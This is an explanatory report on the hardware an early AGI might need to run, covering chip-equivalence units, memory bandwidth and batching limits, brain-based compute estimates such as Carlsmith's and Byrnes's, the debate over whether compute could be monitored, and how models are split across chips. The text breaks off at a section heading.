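# How much hardware early AGI would need: cluster sizes, model parallelism and the cost of running many agents

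## What it means to run an early AGI, and how its hardware is counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a skilled human can do. An early AGI is one of the first such systems, before engineers have spent years making it cheaper to operate. It would need computing power both for training and for running. Developers train a model once, by passing enormous amounts of data through it over weeks or months and adjusting it as they go. Running the trained model takes chips and electricity for every second it works. This section is about the hardware needed to run an early AGI.

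Training and running models draw on the same stock of chips. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), a calculation for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used around 44% of it to run models and the rest for training and experiments.

The amount of hardware an early AGI needs affects who could deploy it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an online essay, argues that it also affects regulation. Governments could hope to monitor the places that have clusters of thousands of high-end chips, but they would have much less hope of monitoring AGI that can run on a gaming PC. The essay also discusses the worry about a compute overhang, in which the hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does, so the first working program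 could spread across existing data centres almost at once. The less hardware each system needs, the larger the overhang already is.

### Weights, operations and memory

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when the model runs. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. Each of these operations is a FLOP, an arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small part of the weights, called the active parameters. Denain and colleagues guess that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so it would need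 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

Chips must also hold the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged beside the processor. The space the weights take up depends on how many bits are used to store each number. Developers have gone from 32 bits per number down to 8 or 4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and as a rough rule each halving also doubles the chip's arithmetic speed. The number of bits can fall little further. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists at 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill ten of them.

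Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, limits how fast a model can generate text, because the chip must reread the weights in use for every new token. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to read its whole memory about 42 times a second. If a model filled that memory and used all its weights for every token, the chip could generate at most about 42 tokens a second in a single stream of text, without methods that guess several tokens ahead.

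Since chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion only on arithmetic speed. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy. It counts only arithmetic speed, so it can miss much of what determines how many agents a data centre can run. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth. Amazon's Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's arithmetic speed and a similar amount of memory (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*), so the 1.5 million chips that make up one million H100e have about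 50% more memory than a million H100s. In November 2026 Jason Li introduced an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing power alone grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

### Instances, copies and agents

An instance is one full set of a model's weights loaded on a chip or group of chips. It can serve many users or tasks at once because they all use the same weights. A copy is one stream of work on an instance. It has its own context, which consists of the instructions, documents and earlier output it must keep available. An agent is a copy that has tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and works through a task over many steps.

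Writers often say "millions of instances" when they mean copies, but adding an instance takes much more hardware than adding a copy. A new instance needs memory for another set of weights, while a new copy on an existing instance needs memory only for its own context, which is stored as intermediate results called the KV cache.

### The formula, with an example

Nearly every published estimate comes down to one division:

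number of agents = hardware available ÷ hardware per agent at a chosen speed

The simplest estimate of the hardware each agent needs counts only arithmetic, at two operations per active parameter for each token, multiplied by the tokens per second. Fuller estimates add memory and bandwidth, and a hypothetical example shows how much these change the result.

Take a model with one trillion parameters, all in use for every token, at one byte each. Load it on a server of eight chips with 2 terabytes of memory and 60 terabytes a second of bandwidth, slightly less than SemiAnalysis lists for eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The weights occupy 1 terabyte. If each agent's context takes 10 gigabytes, the other terabyte has room for 100 agents. To give every agent its next token, the chips read all 2 terabytes, which takes a thirtieth of a second, so each agent writes 30 tokens a second. Changing one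 assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Agents on the server | Chips per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 1 trillion parameters, 10 GB of context, 30 tokens a second | 100 | 0.08 |
| Context twice as long (20 GB) | 50 | 0.16 |
| Model half as large again (1.5 trillion parameters) | 50 | 0.16 |
| Speed of 50 tokens a second | 20 | 0.4 |

Raising the speed reduces the number of agents the most. At 50 tokens a second, the chips have time to read only 1.2 terabytes per round, and the weights take up 1 terabyte of that, leaving 0.2 for contexts. Running slower than 30 tokens a second doesn't allow more agents, because the memory is already full. With 2 trillion parameters, the weights would fill the server's memory and leave no room for any agents.

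An agent working alone on this server would still tie up all eight chips, because it takes all eight to hold the model's weights. One AGI can therefore be said to need either eight chips, the number required to run a single agent, or 0.08, each agent's share when many run on the server at once. It is not always clear which figure a published estimate gives.

Counting arithmetic alone would have given 600 agents instead of the 100 that memory allows, because eight B300s can do 36,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and each agent in the starting case needs 60 trillion. With 100 agents, five sixths of the chips' arithmetic capacity would be idle. Such low use is normal in practice. Denain and colleagues assume that OpenAI gets between 5% and 30% of the theoretical maximum when it runs its models. Serving each user faster also reduces a chip's total output. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs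 H200*, the measured output of an H200 falls from about 540 tokens a second to 138 and then to 40 as the test requires faster service for each user.

### What "real time" can mean

The speed chosen in the formula is usually "real time", a loose term that most often means the pace at which people handle language. People speak at around 150 words a minute (roughly 3 tokens a second) and read silently at around 240 (roughly 5 tokens a second). Denain and colleagues use 380 words a minute, about 8 tokens a second, as the speed of thought. Forecasters often use 10 words or 10 tokens a second and treat the two as the same, although 10 words are closer to 13 tokens.

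A model that writes at a human pace can still take longer than a person to finish a task. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At 10 tokens a second, that takes between 3 and 28 hours. To keep up with the person, the model would have to write 28 to 280 tokens a second, and the example above suggests how that would affect the number of agents per chip. The ratio depends heavily on the task (in translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human's thinking time would imply), and a later model may use fewer tokens. Still, an estimate that fixes the speed at 10 tokens a second implicitly assumes that a model gets as much work done per token as a human does.

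When an agent answers a colleague, the delay before its first token also matters. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark, as NVIDIA describes it, measures how many agents a machine can serve at once while meeting targets for both that delay and the speed of the tokens that follow.

Robots have even stricter timing requirements. A robot catching a falling cup needs its next command within a fraction of a second, and a correct command that arrives late is useless. This affects whether AGIs could keep an industrial economy going without people. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes a scenario that starts with one AGI server and one remotely operated robot body. The robot builds a second from salvaged parts, and the number keeps doubling. The essay acknowledges that this story "basically falls apart" if every robot needs 10,000 high-end chips to move in real time.

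### Three questions that estimates confuse

Even with the speed settled, two careful people can give wildly different numbers because they have different systems in mind.

"Early AGI" may mean the first AGI as first built. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* disputes the common view that this system will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the largest cluster in the world. It argues that far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group might find a better method and get it working on whatever machines it has. That is possible, but it would require a new kind of algorithm. Another reason to doubt the common view, which doesn't depend on a new algorithm, is that training a model takes far more chips than running it. Epoch AI puts frontier projects at tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, whereas the weights of DeepSeek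 V4 Pro would fit on ten. An early AGI could still fill a cluster if it had to think at enormous length or try each problem many times.

Some estimates are of the hardware that the same ability will need after years of optimisation. The estimate of a single gaming graphics card is one of these, since the essay assumes that "a few years" of work on efficiency have already gone by. Another is a forecast the essay quotes from the prediction website Metaculus, where 108 people gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the peak output of about 150 H100s, for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. The two estimates also assume different abilities. The essay's is for a system that matches a scientist of John von Neumann's rank, and its author considers the Metaculus bar much lower.

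The time allowed for optimisation can matter more than anything else in the estimate. In a September 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of around 2,000 in three years. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate may not apply to long office tasks, and part of any fall in cost comes from better chips. Even so, an estimate for "AGI" that gives no date could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

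The remaining question is how many agents could work at once on all the chips that a company, or the world, has. The answer depends almost entirely on the average share of hardware each agent uses, and little on how much hardware one instance needs. Denain and colleagues estimate 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They count only work on tasks that the models of the time could do, so the figure measures hardware capacity, not how many jobs OpenAI could fill.

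Published estimates of the hardware needed to run a single human-level system range from one gaming graphics card to a large share of a data centre. Estimates of the size of an AI workforce start at about 100,000 agents on OpenAI's chips, a figure reached by dividing the chips' computing power by that of a human brain. At the high end, Epoch AI thinks the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents, or billions with efficient open models. Most of this spread comes from differences in the kinds of evidence used, so this report examines each kind in turn: the comparison to the brain, the engineering of serving, measured tests, training clusters, a worked scenario, counts of chips and tokens, prices, and the ownership of chips.

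## Estimates drawn from the human brain

Nobody can measure how much hardware an AGI needs before one exists, but the human brain already does the work an AGI is supposed to do. If someone can express the brain's activity in arithmetic operations per second, that number is a first guess at the computing speed an AGI would need.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, which detects edges and motion in about a million patches of an image ten times a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴). An earlier version of the calculation, which Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*,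 used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, and came to only 10 trillion. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. A good gaming card now performs over 80 trillion operations a second, close to his estimate of 100 trillion.

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computation by counting signals at synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists nine such counts, from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. They differ mainly in their figures for how many synapses there are and how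 often each is active. All nine rest on the assumption that signals at synapses are the right thing to count, so if that is wrong, their agreement is no evidence that the estimates are right.

### Carlsmith's mechanistic method

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other. Whatever happens inside a cell, the reasoning goes, it can affect how well the brain performs a task only by changing what the cell sends out. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses and nudges the voltage of the neurons on the other side. The main calculation is a product of three numbers:

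synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith differs most from Bostrom on the firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but each spike uses energy, and Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second. Using one spike per second instead of 100 reduces Bostrom's total to about 10¹⁵.

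One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 covers complications, such as changes in a spike's effect over the following milliseconds. Modelling a neuron also requires computing whether it fires. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter summary of the work, Carlsmith (2020) allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He thinks learning plausibly fits in the same range, though he is less sure of it. He guesses that the brain's other forms of signalling add little, because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

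Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough. His central figure is therefore half an H100, and his main range runs from a two-hundredth of a chip to 50 chips. Reaching 10²¹ would take 500,000 H100s, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has. There is some basis for a figure that high, because a neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one neuron in detail could imply about that much for the whole brain.

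Other methods don't narrow the range much. Applying Moravec's approach to modern software gives far higher numbers. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure of a billion. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith counts this as only weak evidence that his own range is too low, since such networks may be an inefficient way to do what the retina does. He also compares an image-recognition program with the visual cortex and gets 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he calls two of the inputs "very made-up".

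Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge of that kind, but not the minimum number or how to lay them. He assumes that the software exists and that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. Dividing a company's total computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to estimate how many agents it could run relies on the same assumptions. This kind of calculation gave Epoch AI an estimate of about 100,000 agents for OpenAI, compared with 7 million from token counts.

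### The argument for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also accounts for memory and bandwidth, and still arrives at a very low estimate. In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC of that date, with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both forecasts assume that the method for building the AGI has been widely known for about three years. He would shorten that period if AGIs helped with the optimisation, and lengthen it if only a few people knew the method.

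Byrnes begins by lowering Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses. He traces the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding, and he prefers the low end of the range of firing rates. That leaves 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second, and he allows one FLOP for each.

Byrnes argues that even this is far too much, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip without imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take thousands of times longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes suggests that the saving might be a factor of 100, though he acknowledges that he offers no justification for that figure. He later added an example from video games. A perfectly faithful emulator of a 1990 Nintendo console struggled to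 run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while emulators good enough to play on ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, a difference of about a hundredfold in clock speed. But the people who wrote those emulators knew what the console was supposed to do, and nobody knows that about most of the brain.

Byrnes keeps the factor of 100 as a safety margin and takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very generous upper limit. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close enough to that limit given how rough the estimate is.

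He next estimates how much an adult brain knows by comparing it with a language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and he guesses that they would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times more vocabulary, gossip, entomology and so on than any person, so a person's share of such knowledge would fit in about 1 gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex seems to store such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculates that a person would accumulate 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which he thinks is more than people do.

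This result is odd because the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so each would be storing a thousandth of a bit. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information. If one piece of knowledge is used in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses.

The last step is to consider the card's memory bandwidth, which is 1,000 gigabytes a second. At that rate, the card could read everything the AGI knows 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought, though he has no tight argument for it. He also notes that people don't search their whole memory with each thought. For example, someone may not remember a particular drawing from eighth grade until a friend reminds them, which suggests that most knowledge is inactive at any moment.

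### What the memory correction changes

In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10-gigabyte figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reputedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might compress to 3 gigabytes, and Peek could also recite material that compresses badly, such as phone books. Byrnes was then comfortable only with a ceiling of about 100 gigabytes.

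An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Everything fits on one card with memory left over at the old ceiling, but takes five cards at the new one. The table also includes the range Byrnes gives as possible if his whole argument about memory is confused and one should count synapses instead. It assumes that the knowledge is split equally across the cards and that no time is lost to communication between them.

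| Stored knowledge | RTX 4090 cards needed to hold it | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB (January 2023 ceiling) | 1 | 100 |
| 100 GB (June 2024 ceiling) | 5 | 50 |
| 10 TB (low end, counting synapses) | 417 | 42 |
| 100 TB (high end, counting synapses) | 4,167 | 42 |

A single card doesn't have room for 100 gigabytes, so most of the knowledge would have to sit in the PC's slower main memory. Even with enough room, the card could read all of it only ten times a second. One H200 could hold all of it and read it 48 times a second.

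Byrnes did not change his headline probabilities. He said that he already had plenty of slack on memory, and that he doesn't go above 75% and 85% mainly because there may be something he hasn't thought of. This is defensible, because 100 gigabytes is a ceiling and the true figure could still be under 24. His point about dormant knowledge also helps, since the card could hold what is active and fetch the rest when needed. But the original argument had all the knowledge on the card and read 100 times a second, which fails at the new ceiling. His probabilities stayed the same when one of their main inputs rose tenfold, so they rest mostly on general judgement.

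Byrnes made a second correction at the same time. A network generally learns better when it has much more storage than its final knowledge requires, and he believes a real AGI must keep learning while it works, so it might need the extra storage permanently. But he argues that this kind of learning accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity, so the AGI could do most of its thinking with a compact version of what it knows.

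### Cannell's objections, and sparse activity

Jacob Cannell, whose criticism of a draft led Byrnes to lower his probabilities a little, had argued that training an AGI would take around 1,000 GPUs because of memory, not arithmetic. According to Byrnes, Cannell doubts that a single card would be enough because a program has to do more arithmetic to use compressed knowledge, and because he finds it hard to believe that GPT-3 knew 100 times more than a person when people are so much more capable.

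On the point about knowledge, Byrnes replies that people stand out for their ability to work out things they don't know, which he attributes to how they learn rather than how much they have stored. Another reader objected that he was assuming his conclusion, since nobody knows how much storage human-level ability takes. That objection seems right. The guess of 100 times is the weakest number in the essay, and the 10-gigabyte figure was derived directly from it.

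To test whether compression requires more arithmetic, he compares GPT-3 with the brain. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it handles language and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then one thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. On those figures, GPT-3 does ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain. If the brain's bulky storage were there to save arithmetic, GPT-3 should do less. A commenter redid the calculation with 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain and a higher FLOP count for GPT-3, and the brain came out slightly ahead. Both values for the brain are within Carlsmith's range, so the comparison can't settle whether compression requires more arithmetic. It also treats one pass through GPT-3 as equal to one human thought, which is generous to GPT-3.

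The same commenter raised what is probably the most serious technical difficulty. GPUs reach their rated speed only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, but most synapses in the brain are inactive at any instant. Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A GPU that processes every possible connection, including the zeros, at 100 steps a second would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's ceiling. If the program instead fetches each connection from memory only when needed, it reads roughly a byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is the combined memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

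The bandwidth problem doesn't depend on imitating neurons. An RTX 4090 can do about 83 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A language model with one-byte weights does two operations with each weight it reads, so a card generating a single stream of text would leave about 98% of its arithmetic capacity idle. A data centre avoids this by using each weight it reads for many copies of the model at once, but a gaming PC running one AGI has only one copy. To reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the AGI would have to do about 100 operations with each byte it read.

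Byrnes's essay contains two possible defenses of the single-card estimate. If one piece of knowledge takes part in 1,000 calculations, as he suggests to explain the surplus of synapses, that might provide the necessary reuse. Or, if writing the algorithm directly for the chip cuts the computation by a factor of 100, the AGI needs only 10¹² FLOP/s, or one operation per byte, which the card can manage without reuse. Neither claim has been shown to be false, but the estimate needs at least one of them to be true, and the evidence for both is thin.

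A second commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated the memory needed by a program that copies the brain connection by connection. With 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and one byte per connection, it would need 68 terabytes. He calculated that this would take 960 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPUs, at a cost of $24 million for the GPUs alone. Byrnes replied that there is no reason to copy the brain so literally, when existing models handle language, speech and images with 100 to 100,000 times less memory. Nearly all of the gap between the estimates of one GPU and 1,000 comes from this disagreement over whether to base memory requirements on the number of synapses or the amount of knowledge.

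### Why the exact number matters less for monitoring

Byrnes thinks governments could not monitor gaming cards, many of which are already in private hands. By his count, Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently most of them to individuals. He doesn't think controls on training would solve the problem either, because he expects a trained model's weights to leak eventually, and people could then modify the model with far less hardware than it took to train.

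Training might also take little computation. A person who becomes a competent engineer by age 20 has used about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of engineering work takes. Byrnes quotes an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio of training to a year of work could be several hundred million for AI. If the human ratio applied, anyone who could run an AGI on a gaming PC could also train one on untraceable hardware. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference, but he guesses that the low ratio would apply to AGI.

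Byrnes doubts that responsible organisations' lead would help much, even if their large clusters always ran smarter systems than gaming PCs could. A system that can design and release a new pandemic is dangerous even if other systems are much smarter, and the organisations with the smarter systems might fail to use them for defence.

The monitoring argument holds even if the estimate behind it is much too low. The memory correction raises the requirement from one gaming card to five, which are just as hard to trace, and even 100 cards would be affordable for a small company. The argument fails at around 1,000 data-centre GPUs, which cost tens of millions of dollars and need a building to house them.

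### Forecasts, and the first design

In January 2023, Byrnes cited a Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his own ceiling. The question, which Anthony Aguirre (2019) set in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, counted a full brain emulation as well as an AI that passes a strict Turing test or otherwise reaches parity with people. By November 2025, the median on Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019) was 1.6 × 10¹⁷ from 126 forecasters, equal to the peak output of about 80 H100s. The median had also been 1.6 × 10¹⁷ in October 2024, and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ in February 2025. The estimate had therefore roughly halved over nearly three years of rapid progress in AI.

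The forecast's spread is more informative than its median. The middle half runs from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about four RTX 4090s to 27,000 H100s. Metaculus forecasters also put a 7% chance on less than 10¹² FLOP/s and a 4% chance on more than 10²⁶. Byrnes's ceiling falls in the lowest quarter of the forecast, but the distribution is so wide that this does little to refute it.

The forecasters and Byrnes all allow years for optimisation, which an early AGI would not have had. Byrnes thinks the most likely way for him to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more is that researchers miss some principle the brain uses to save computation, make up for it with scale, and still haven't found it a few years later. For a first system, his estimate could be that far off even if researchers found the principle soon afterwards. The brain is good evidence that some design can do human-level work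 with modest computing power, perhaps as little as Byrnes says, but it doesn't limit how much a different design might need.

The human brain doesn't set a lower limit on the hardware AGI needs either. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a program can play chess much better than any human with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes estimates that such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Science may turn out to be more like chess in this respect than people expect, or much less like it. If the first AGI is a very large language model, its hardware needs will depend on how many weights it has, how much context each copy carries and how engineers spread it over their chips. None of these can be worked out from a synapse count.

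## How one model runs across many chips, and what limits its speed

If the first AGI is a large language model, it will write one token at a time, and the work required for each token will determine how many chips it needs. Such a model is a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers. For every new token, the chips take a list of several thousand numbers through the layers in order. Each layer multiplies the list by its own weights, which the chips read from memory. Each layer also has a part called attention, which compares the new token with everything in the model's context. Recomputing the results needed for this comparison for every token would take far more arithmetic, so the chips store them in the KV cache and reread it at each step.

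The copy has one new token when the numbers leave the last layer. The next step can't begin before then, because it needs that token as input. A company can't have half its chips write the tenth token of an answer while the other half write the ninth, however many chips it owns, unless it guesses what the ninth will be.

For a copy working alone, the top speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies this limit to a phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second. Running a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the phone could write at most 19 tokens a second, which is about what current flagship phones achieve. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, also comes close to the limit. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports that each step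 took 1.12 to 1.27 times as long as reading the weights would take at the advertised bandwidth.

### Batching and the time per step

Copies in a batch, meaning those that advance in the same step, share each read of the weights, but the chips must read every copy's KV cache separately. The time for a step is then roughly:

time per step = the larger of (weights + batch size × KV cache) ÷ bandwidth and arithmetic ÷ FLOP/s, plus communication delay

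A chip can fetch numbers from memory while it multiplies others, so each step takes only as long as the longer of the two times. Each copy's speed is one token divided by the time per step, and the machine's total output is that speed multiplied by the batch size.

Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses a version of this formula to find the best batch size when contexts are short, which is the size at which reading the weights takes the same time as the arithmetic. On an H100, that is about 300 copies. With fewer copies, the chip is idle part of the time while weights load, which raises the cost per token without making any copy faster, while adding more copies slows them all down without making tokens cheaper.

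Long contexts reduce the benefit of larger batches, because the KV caches grow with the batch. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of context, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven copies at that context length, the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. A larger batch then no longer helps much, since each added copy adds another 36 gigabytes to read.

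Models differ greatly in how much memory they need to store context. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needs only about 60 kilobytes per token by Erdil's estimate, but its attention step requires several times as much arithmetic. Ten gigabytes would hold 167,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 but only 28,000 for Mistral Large 2. This difference matters for agents because their contexts fill up with documents, program output and records of their earlier steps. According to Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million.

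Zhao and Liu add that a chip can run out of memory before it reaches its arithmetic or bandwidth limit. An operator then has to add chips just to hold the caches, even though the existing chips have spare arithmetic capacity.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Before a copy writes anything, the chips process its prompt, which contains its instructions and documents, in a phase called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can take thousands of its tokens through a layer together and use each weight thousands of times per read from memory. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill. In the writing phase, called decode, each read of a weight serves only one token per copy, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

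Erdil estimates that at practical speeds and with short contexts, chips use only a third to a fifth as much of their arithmetic capacity in decode as in prefill. This fits the prices AI companies charge. OpenAI, for example, charged much less for GPT-4o's input tokens than for its output tokens.

Decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening. A forecast that extrapolates only FLOP/s will therefore tend to overstate how many agents future chips can run.

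### Three ways to split a model

A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, and even if they did, one chip would take too long to read them. Engineers divide the work among many chips in several ways, often in combination.

Tensor parallelism cuts the weights of every layer into slices and gives each chip one slice. All the chips work on the same token at the same time, and each computes only part of the result. They have to exchange their parts and add them up, in a step called an all-reduce, before the next calculation can start. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the chips do this twice in every layer for every token. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 all-reduces per token. But each copy of the model runs faster, because each chip reads only its own slice of the weights.

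With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip, so a model spread over four chips needs only three transfers per token. Each token still has to go through every layer in order, with only one chip reading weights for it at any moment, so the split doesn't make the model generate each token faster. It does let a larger model fit, and total output can still be high if the operator keeps several batches moving through the chips at once. With too few batches, some chips stand idle.

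Erdil thinks pipeline parallelism is rarely worth using to run models on Nvidia hardware. If the memory is large enough, an operator can divide the chips into separate instances and get the same total output without any communication between the instances. Mirzaei and Mitra find pipeline parallelism useful for prefill, where there is enough work to keep every stage busy, but find tensor parallelism better for decode. In the tests with DGX Sparks, a model split across two machines also decoded faster with tensor than with pipeline parallelism. Cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4 on a single machine helped more than adding a second machine with either method.

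Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. A layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts (256 in DeepSeek-V3), and a small program picks a few of them for each token. The operator places different experts on different chips. In each layer, the chips make two exchanges, one to send each token's numbers to the chips that hold its experts and one to collect the results. Erdil thinks this needs far less communication than tensor parallelism, because a token's numbers never go to more chips than the token has active experts, no matter how many chips the instance has.

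Whether expert parallelism makes a copy faster depends on how many other copies are running with it. In a large batch, nearly every expert is used, and all the chips read their experts' weights at the same time. A copy running alone needs only the weights of its chosen experts, so the few chips that hold them do the reading and the rest are idle during that part of the layer.

Batch size also determines how many bytes a mixture-of-experts model has to read. If each token uses one expert in *s*, and tokens choose their experts evenly and independently, Erdil calculates that a batch of *b* copies reads a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b* of the expert weights. For a model that uses one expert in 32, this is 3% for a single copy, 27% for ten, 80% for fifty and 96% for a hundred.

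A machine running one copy of a mixture-of-experts model can therefore skip reading nearly all of the weights. A machine running many copies has to read almost all of them, because together the copies use practically every expert, though the arithmetic per token stays just as low. Either way, the memory has to hold all the experts. The simplest estimates of an AI workforce count only the active parameters, which gives the right amount of arithmetic but can badly understate the bytes read and stored.

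### Why more chips stop making a copy faster

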